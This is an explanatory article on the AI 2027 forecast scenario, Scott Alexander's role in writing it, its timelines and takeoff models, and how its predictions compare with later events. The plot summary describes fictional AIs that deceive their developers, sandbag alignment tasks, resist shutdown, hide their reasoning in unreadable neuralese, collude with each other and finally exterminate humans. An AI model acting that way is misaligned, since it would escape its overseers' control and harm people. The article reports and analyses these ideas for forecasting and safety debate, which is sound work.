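# Scott Alexander and AI 2027: his part in the scenario, what it predicts and how it has fared

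## What AI 2027 is and what Scott Alexander did for it

AI 2027 is a forecast of the next few years of artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems become good enough at coding to speed up its own AI research. Around the end of 2027 this loop leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes the best humans at every mental task. By then the plot has split into two endings, and in one of them nearly everyone dies. AI 2027 opens with the prediction that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and it presents the scenario as a "best guess" at what that might look like.

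AI 2027 has five named authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and specialised in AI chips. The fifth, Scott Alexander, is a writer whose blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten have a large following. Many readers first heard of the scenario through him, and some have mistaken it for his own forecast.

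### The post that stopped at 2026

AI 2027 began as a sequel to *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), in which Kokotajlo tried to write the most realistic history of the following five years that he could. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He worked forwards deliberately, arguing that most authors arrange their plots to reach an ending they already know, whereas real events have no planned ending.

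Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached extinction, utopia or something equally final, but the post stops after 2026. He later explained in a comment that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he had found this difficult and confusing to write about. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the podcast that launched AI 2027, he told Patel that he "basically chickened out" and deleted the last chapter. OpenAI then hired him. Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the job limited how far Kokotajlo could speculate in public, so the sequel had to wait until he left.

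In his launch essay, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "He got it all right", and then partly withdrew the claim. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. An AI played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level in 2022, which he had predicted for 2025. The flood of AI propaganda that fills much of the post never came.

One reader graded the post line by line. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) lists 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and rates 19 as fully right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous and 7 as wrong. (Its printed totals for the last two categories are 8 and 6 because of an adding error.) Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. I would not rely heavily on these grades.

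The grader spent about an hour on the predictions and scored them mostly by intuition. Some predictions were as vague as "the hype is building", and several scores changed after Lifland, by then Kokotajlo's colleague, saw them.

Kokotajlo predicted the technology better than he predicted society and industry. He foresaw language models writing notes to themselves before answering, now called chain of thought, and developers letting models run for longer instead of only making them bigger. He also predicted that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. When he went through the post with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, and that the internet had not split into rival ideological territories, each with its own AI. He underestimated chatbot use, predicting that hundreds of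 millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but later put the real number in the billions.

Collier asked him how much this record should make people trust AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he answered. He said the new scenario looked fewer years ahead but had to get more technological transitions right, including an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems speed up AI research. That seems fair, and another reason for caution is that the 2021 post earned its reputation for its predictions about the years before any such explosion, because Kokotajlo had deleted the chapter where it began.

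Alexander told Patel that the team asked him to help with the writing and that he found it hard to refuse, because he admired Kokotajlo's 2021 post and the way Kokotajlo had left OpenAI. The company had wanted Kokotajlo to sign an agreement not to criticise it or lose his equity, and he had refused to sign. Alexander took this as a strong sign of honesty in a field where many people profit from hype.

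### How the team made the scenario

Lifland described the work to Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and the three worked on it for about nine more months. They used the method of the 2021 post, writing one period and then the next until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started over. They wrote the ending in which the companies keep racing first, then added the more hopeful one as a separate branch, which took several attempts.

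The team also tested its ideas in tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing companies, governments and other actors. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, each game opens in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers, and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that moment because it is the last one in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The team reports about 25 games on the main page and more than 30 on the *About Us* page.

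Hundreds of people read drafts of AI 2027. The acknowledgements include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who later recommended the scenario publicly, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry's claims. The people listed reviewed the text but did not necessarily agree with it.

Five research supplements accompany the story. According to Lifland, the estimates of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the text, but the work on timelines came later, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. He told Filan that the timelines and takeoff forecasts shaped the spacing of some milestones but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo, whose own median was 2027 when the writing began, so a flaw in the timelines model weakens the published case for the date but does not explain where it came from.

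### Who did what

According to the site's credits, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote the content of the scenario and both endings, and Alexander "volunteered to rewrite our content in an engaging style". The other four joke that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are theirs.

Lifland has described how the team divided the work. Kokotajlo provided the overall vision and much of the high-level plot. Lifland and Larsen worked on nearly everything, but near the end Lifland shifted towards the timelines and takeoff forecasts while Larsen did much of the drafting. Dean worked part-time and handled computing power and security. Alexander spent substantially less time on the project than any of them, but he rewrote several drafts, including the final one. Lifland thinks he was "probably a very large contributor to the success".

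Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had volunteered part-time since October 2024. He said he had done some of the writing and publicity, but not most of it, and could take no credit for the forecast. He compared his appearance on the podcast to that of a Hollywood actor who sits beside an aid expert to discuss a famine. After the launch, he told Astral Codex Ten readers that he would move most of his AI writing to the team's blog for a while, and he wrote or co-wrote posts there.

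At least one listener who wrote up the podcast nevertheless described AI 2027 as Alexander's new project. The press has mostly avoided this mistake. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) put his questions about the forecast to Kokotajlo alone. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in The Star, explains that the group spent nearly a year on its predictions and then brought in a writer. If anything, the column makes the division too clean. Alexander told Patel that the scenario was "a giant, giant spreadsheet" when he first read it, and turning it into scenes over several drafts gave him a good deal of influence on what readers remember, although the dates and the mechanism are still the other four's work.

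### Why 2027, if the authors expected it later

Much of the argument about AI 2027 depends on the difference between a forecast's mode and its median. The mode is the most likely year for an event. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 holds these views about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts in every field, will arrive. The numbers are invented.

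| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 45% | – |

This forecaster's single most likely year for AGI is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster sees a 70% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. It is common for the median to fall later than the mode in forecasts of new technology, because a delay can last decades but nothing can arrive earlier than tomorrow.

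The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of the team's actual views. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, and he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario was published. Lifland's was 2031. Alexander did not give an exact year in his launch essay but counted himself among the team members whose medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. That is compatible with 2027 being the most likely single year, as the table shows.

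They kept the date because 2027 was still the most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast and, in Alexander's words, "because it would be annoying to change". The second reason is candid but not especially good for a document with the year in its title.

### The complaint about the story and its title

Critics objected that the format made a rough guess look more certain than it was. Ali Farhadi, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the New York Times that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. The reporter, who also expected powerful AI soon, worried that a dramatic plot leaves out duller outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well and causes little trouble. Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of the scenario had felt like science fiction to her. Some people who share the authors' fears worried that the title would make the whole warning easy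 to dismiss if 2027 passed uneventfully.

Kokotajlo sometimes added to the confusion about the date. In the same New York Times column he predicted AI systems "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", without mentioning a median. The scenario can also mislead a hurried reader. In a box at the end of 2026, it calls the course of the following year "roughly our median guess", which such a reader will take as a statement about the date. The authors seem to mean the speed of change once it starts, since they add that it could go about five times slower or faster.

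The team has several reasons for making AI 2027 so specific. Kokotajlo thinks that writing a possibility out in full tests it, because sometimes each step makes sense or the plot sometimes has holes that nobody can fix. He also thinks that people who argue in abstractions such as "fast takeoff" often talk past each other, and would do better to compare stories. On the site, the team adds that concrete predictions let others check years later who was right. Lifland told Filan that a story also reaches a wider audience and feels more real than an abstract argument.

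They all accept that every added detail makes the complete story less likely. Lifland put the chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in the plot at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also argued that a story that always follows the most likely next month will be unrealistically calm. If some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, such a story will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. This is a good argument for a vivid scenario, but it doesn't support the choice of year.

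The team disclosed its doubts about the year from the start. The AI Futures Project stated in the site's first footnote that its median dates were somewhat later than the story's and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". Alexander gave his launch essay the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team wrote a second ending partly because it feared that a single one would make it look too sure of that outcome. But the critics were right that the team put the year in the title and the caveat about its median dates in a footnote.

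On 22 November 2025 the team added a paragraph to the opening of the site, explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Several newspapers still reported around the turn of the year that the team had postponed their doomsday. Some compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 that it had never been confident of 2027, and admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

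## How the scenario gets from coding agents to superintelligence

In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research, so each model speeds up the development of the next. The AI Futures Project measures this speedup with the R&D progress multiplier. When the multiplier is 5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in five months without AI help. Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to turn computing power into ability, rather than buying more chips. Most of the plot of 2027 depends on how fast the multiplier rises.

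### From clumsy agents to a stolen model

In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents bungle many tasks and few people use them. Coding agents do better, taking instructions over Slack and making large changes to software on their own, although the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. Late in the year, OpenBrain is building the world's largest datacentres and finishes training Agent-1 with about 200 times the computation used to train GPT-4. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind.

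By early 2026 Agent-1 has raised the multiplier to 1.5. It can program in practically every language but is bad at even simple long tasks, so its users have to divide the work into small pieces. China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, is falling behind. In mid-2026 its leader starts to nationalise AI research under DeepCent and to gather chips at a huge site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. His spies think they can steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, so he must decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model. At the end of 2026 a cheap version of Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

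In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection, so the company decides not to release it. In February Chinese agents, who have held off until now, steal the model. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4% of it from each of some 25 servers in less than two hours. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but they do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks.

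Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help OpenBrain make two discoveries, which lead to Agent-3 in March 2027. One is neuralese, in which a model passes its internal vectors back to itself. Today's language models mostly have to carry their thoughts forward as text, and each fragment of a word holds only about 17 bits of information. Neuralese could carry more than 1,000 times as much, but people could not read it. The other discovery is a better form of self-training, in which OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time or run as many copies, keeps the best answers, trains a new model to reach them directly, and repeats the process.

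Agent-3 is the scenario's superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier on algorithmic progress rises only to 4. It reaches 10 in June and 25 in August. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4 and the multiplier is about 50, which means OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

### More than a century of research in about a year

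A separate model covers the dates after March 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the superhuman coder arrives on schedule and estimates how long the remaining steps to superintelligence would take. It defines four milestones and estimates the multiplier each would bring and how long human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI help or extra computing power.

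| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Median time to the next milestone, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, 30 times faster than the company's top coder, with 30 agents for every human researcher | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research, including choosing what to study | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
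| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the best human researchers by twice the gap between those researchers and the company's median | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | Surpass the best human professionals by a similar margin at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The last column adds up to 118 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland converted this to calendar time by dividing each gap by the multiplier, which keeps rising while the AIs do the work. For example, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher requires four years of human research, which would take a little under ten months at a constant multiplier of 5. If the multiplier instead climbs smoothly from 5 to 25, the first year's worth of research takes about two months, the last takes about two and a half weeks, and the whole step takes just under five months. Their simulation gave a median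 of about four months, partly because they saw a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

Their median estimate for the whole process was about 13 months, which puts superintelligence in April 2028, slightly later than in the story. Their 80% interval for that date runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. For the 95-year gap alone, the interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

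The multiplier applies only to algorithms. According to the scenario, about half of AI progress normally comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and AI researchers cannot build chip factories quickly. If algorithms improve five times as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 times as fast. For the multiplier of 10 in June 2027, the same calculation yields 5.5, and AI 2027 gives "about 5x".

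The multiplier is also relative to what humans could do alone at that point, and the faster pace would not necessarily last. AI 2027 gives the example of the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4. If that cost had been halving every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before researchers ran out of improvements.

### Where the multipliers come from

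Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder writes code perhaps 100 times faster than a company's engineers, but researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and decide which to run next. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the company's chips better. With code always ready, the company can move its chips to the most urgent project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments and waste fewer of them on bugs. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied several such guesses to get a total gain of 5.8 times, then settled on 5.

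To estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up research, they first imagined everyone at the company thinking 30 times faster. Each person would then have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. Informal polls of researchers suggested that this shortage would cut the pace to about 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of roughly 7 (30 × 0.22). They tripled this for having 30 times as many workers and multiplied it by 2.5 because every worker would be as good as the best human. They then lowered the estimate to 26 because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. A survey of five current and former employees of AI companies gave 24 after adjustments. Listing the individual speed-ups, as they had done for the coder, gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

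The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from eight friends of the team who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Above the human range, nearly everything depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The median answer in the same small survey was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the taste of its best ones instead of median taste. The superintelligent researcher is two such jumps beyond the superhuman one, which multiplies progress by 3.25 squared, or about 10, and raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that returns to taste level off among the best humans, so they assume that taste can improve far beyond the human range, which is plausible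 but which nobody has measured.

The 19-year gap is sensitive to the model's inputs. The model assumes ten years of human work to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher and five more to reach the superhuman one, so total effort grows by a factor of 1.5. The next jump is twice as large, so the model applies the factor twice, and 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 34 years, or 19 more. If the five years had been ten, the same method would have given a gap of 60 years.

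This stems from a disagreement over a quantity called r, the number of times AI research ability doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement on fixed hardware comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, improvements come more and more slowly. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, who built an influential economic model of AI takeoff, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who worked on a model at the research group Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for data and experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that Davidson mainly measures how much less compute it takes to match an old model, and so undercounts abilities that the old methods could never have reached with any amount of compute. Their objection is reasonable, but they concede that such gains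 are hard to measure.

### The argument about bottlenecks

The best-known criticism of the takeoff model is *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* by Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts. Amdahl's law is a rule from computing that the parts of a process left unchanged limit the total gain from speeding up the rest. In Newman's example, AI is superhuman at most activities in AI research but gives little help with ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, the whole process can go at most 100 times faster, however good the AI is at the rest.

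Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to answer this objection in advance, arguing that an AI that picked much better experiments would speed up research even if each experiment took as long as before. Newman found this insufficient because AI research also involves collecting data, designing tests and many other jobs, and better choices in one of them cannot make up for delays in all the others.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a better answer, which Newman quotes in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Greenblatt pointed out that each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill. A system that excels at most of AI research but is stuck on ten activities is not yet a superhuman AI researcher, so the multiplier of 25 does not apply to it. Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would hold back progress after each milestone.

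However, the reply implies that a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build, because it must be good at everything that could slow research down. Greenblatt himself thought it would probably have to match the best humans at basically everything except vision. Newman concluded that he might expect the milestones to take longer. The argument therefore shifts from how fast progress is after the superhuman coder to how soon that coder arrives, and its builders won't have a superhuman coder to help them.

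Newman also kept some doubts about the largest multipliers. In *When Decades Become Days* he worked out what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require: choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, losing none to bugs that might otherwise have ruined half of them, and using 25 times less computing power per experiment. Any one of these would be remarkable. He added that the AIs would have to become superhuman at business or biology almost entirely inside a datacentre. Waymo, the self-driving car company, learned only after renting a car park in San Francisco that its idle cars would honk at one another all night. This last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because faster thinking does little to speed up feedback from the outside world.

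### The curve that reaches infinity

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement, estimates how soon the superhuman coder will arrive. It uses two methods, and the simpler one extends a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. METR times skilled humans on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best public model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded on 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median guess for the horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's was ten years, while Jurkovic's was six weeks.

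Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and another 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, objected to the superexponential curve.

Going from a time horizon of 15 minutes to one of ten working years takes about 16 doublings. That is about six years if every doubling takes 4.5 months, and about three if the first takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last. However many shrinking doublings there are, they add up to no more than 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the time horizon on this curve becomes infinite before the end of 2028, wherever it starts. If the best model of early 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, a time horizon 60 times shorter, the ten-year horizon would arrive less than four months later, compared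 with more than two years later under steady doubling. The forecast with shrinking doublings therefore depends very little on how capable present-day AI is.

An AI that could do any task a human can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the idea is not absurd. Lifland and Jurkovic argued for the curve on two grounds. The horizon had been doubling faster since 2024, though they admitted that this rested on few data points. They also argued that for humans, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. These are good reasons to take accelerating growth seriously, but they don't justify fixing the rate at 10%.

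Lifland agreed with some of titotal's criticisms. He had already revised the models in May 2025 after earlier feedback, moving his median for the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 in the time-horizon model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. The team later reported a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, making the forecast about nine months too early. It also added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced both supplements that December, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, in large part because the team now expects less help from AI before that point.

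Even in April 2025, the supplement published with the scenario supported the 2027 date less than readers might assume. Once Lifland allowed for factors outside the models, his median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030. A group of professional forecasters the team consulted said 2033.

### Ten people decide about Agent-4

In the story, Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. OpenBrain has trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a few areas where answers can be checked, OpenBrain cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest during training. Agent-4 ends up wanting to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

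The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover in contexts that don't call for them. But the probes also give false alarms, and because Agent-4 thinks in neuralese, nobody can read its reasoning directly. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic.

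In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

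In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that stop the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which the company starts using in November 2027. Agent-5 wins over the committee and then the government through ordinary lobbying, done extremely well. The AI Futures Project describes December as probably the last month when humans could still have kept control. In 2028 the AIs on both sides persuade their governments to build robot factories and weapons to keep up with each other. By the end of the year the new factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which in fact serves a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. Humans live in luxury until mid-2030, when they get in the way of the expanding robot economy. Consensus-1 then kills nearly all of them with biological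 weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question the isolated copies about their earlier work, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They then build Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. It makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, but it can't hide its plans. To protect the American lead, the president forces OpenBrain's rivals to sell it most of their computing power. By January 2028 the researchers have an aligned model whose reasoning they can read, and by April its successor, Safer-4, is superintelligent.

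China's AI is still misaligned. In July 2028 it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in which it would betray its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. A bloodless coup brings democracy to China around 2030, and a world government forms under American control. Even in this ending, a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials has held power over the AIs, and the AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee gives up that power.

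The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months. In roughly three months, with AIs doing most of the work, researchers solve a problem they had previously been unable to solve. The team admits that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. It presents the ending as muddling through with a lot of luck and does not recommend it as a plan. In a scenario from early 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the team changed two premises. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and it no longer discovers Agent-4's misalignment and shuts it down, as it does in the slowdown ending.

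## What Alexander himself has argued and forecast

In his first podcast appearance, on the day AI 2027 came out, Alexander joined Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's show and defended the scenario for three hours. His own forecast was slower. He told Patel that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario, and that he was defending it against a hypothetical sceptic who thought it impossible. Most of his arguments that day therefore support a weaker claim than the scenario's, that an intelligence explosion within a few years is likely enough to prepare for.

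### The argument with Patel

Patel asked why people shouldn't start by giving something so wild a 0.01% chance, and demand extremely strong evidence before treating it as the most likely outcome. Alexander replied that no starting point is neutral. AI had improved steadily for years, he said, so people who expect nothing much to happen are predicting that the improvement will stop and need to explain why. He thought "nothing ever happens" had been the most consistently wrong prediction of all.

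This shifts the burden of proof, but less than Alexander suggested. If the trend continues, AI will get better every year, but an intelligence explosion also requires the trend to steepen sharply, which needs separate evidence.

Alexander tried to make the sudden acceleration seem less strange by suggesting that people think of the team's timelines as running to 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress squeezed into 2027 and 2028. He said most people would agree that researchers will have fixed the failings of today's AI by 2100, and that the scenario only has this progress arriving early. This makes the claim easier to picture, but it doesn't answer sceptics who doubt that AI can compress research so much.

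He also appealed to history, arguing that research already moves perhaps a thousand times faster than in the Stone Age and that far more changed between 1900 and 2000 than between 600 and 700. In some economic models, a larger population has more ideas, those ideas support a larger population, and growth keeps accelerating. On this view, this feedback loop broke around 1960, when population growth slowed. AI researchers, which a company can copy at will, would restart it until it hit a new bottleneck. When Patel objected that earlier transitions had been smoother, Alexander said economists lack the data to tell whether history follows one smooth curve or a series of jumps.

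Patel doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI back. His friends at the AI companies had told him that only 20 or 30 people on a core team make the important algorithmic breakthroughs. He argued that if more people helped that much, Google would move all its best staff onto the problem and OpenAI would hire every Harvard mathematics PhD. Kokotajlo conceded most of this, since the team's model relies mainly on faster thinking and better experiments rather than on extra copies. But that concession is in tension with Alexander's account of history, in which progress accelerates because there are more minds. If a million new researchers would mostly wait for computing power, the slowdown after 1960 is a poor guide to what AI will do.

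They also disagreed about how all these AIs would learn to work together. Patel pointed out that humans took a very long time to invent institutions such as the joint-stock company. Alexander compared the AIs to ants and bees, which cooperate closely because they share their genes, and asked Patel to imagine starting a business with a hundred identical twins who would never betray him. Patel accepted that the AIs might share goals but doubted that they would know how to run such an organisation. Kokotajlo answered that even if learning this took five years, AIs running at 50 times human speed would have 250 years of experience. This is a fair argument that the AIs could learn to work together, but the scenario allows only six to eight months for it, and five years would push its ending into the 2030s.

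### Why had language models discovered nothing?

Patel asked why language models, which have absorbed much of what people have written, had not connected any of it to make a discovery. His example was a researcher who noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in a way that resembles migraine, and tried supplements as a treatment. Alexander said people mostly can't do this on demand either. For example, "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" all go back to an old word for luck, but few English speakers notice until someone tells them. Patel countered with the example of David Anthony, who argued from shared words for wheels and horses that many European and Indian languages had a common source, years before genetic evidence supported him. Alexander thought such insights come from years of work, good instincts about what to try and some luck.

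Kokotajlo's answer was more practical. When an AI can't do something, he asks whether anyone trained it to. Nobody had seriously trained language models to find new connections, and he thought such training would be hard to set up.

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. So language models now make discoveries, including some of the hardest kind.

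The result fits Kokotajlo's explanation well. A computer can check a proof, so companies can train models on mathematics far more easily than on noticing an unexpected link in medicine. Part of Patel's question remains open, because proving a famous conjecture is different from spotting a connection that nobody has asked about. Patel has since changed his view considerably and now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

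The podcast also contains a few predictions about the end of 2025, all from Kokotajlo. He expected AI agents to have mostly stopped making basic mouse-click errors by then, but still to be unable to work alone for long. Patel asked whether an agent could organise a happy hour at his office. Kokotajlo thought one would "kind of" manage it, but unreliably. He also expected somebody to post on Twitter about an agent that had successfully run their party.

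We can't learn much from these predictions because they are too vague. One enthusiastic post would be enough to fulfill the prediction about the party, and it is unclear how many clicking errors "mostly" allows. The claim about working alone is more specific, but Kokotajlo did not say how long a "long period" was.

### What he took from the project

Five days after the launch, Alexander published *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, listing the ways working on the scenario had changed his mind. He stressed that the opinions were his and not necessarily the team's.

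Alexander expected AI-enabled hacking to alarm governments before AI-enabled bioweapons did. He reasoned that AI was improving especially fast at coding, that hackers need no laboratory, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected governments to then step in and treat AI companies somewhat like uranium miners, without fully nationalising them. He thought this would be good for biosecurity, because some rules might exist by the time AI could help build a biological weapon.

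Much of this happened in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

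Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that three US agencies issued a joint statement in early December on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Alexander was right about hacking and about governments stepping in without nationalising the companies. It is still unknown whether the new controls will also help against bioweapons.

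His forecast about open models, whose weights anyone can download, was less accurate. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the leading companies were a year or two ahead of them and that this would not change. Because the scenario's intelligence explosion also takes a year or two, open models would be only somewhat better than the AIs of 2025 when the leaders passed human level, and so could not act as a check on superintelligence. By late 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, trailed the best public ones by some months.

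That comparison understates how far behind the open models are, because the leading companies have stronger systems that they have not released. Alexander's conclusion could also hold even if the gap were shorter. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a five-month lead is worth about four years of progress at the old pace.

He also expected the danger of hacking to pressure companies to hold back open models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, responded to the danger but still released its model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

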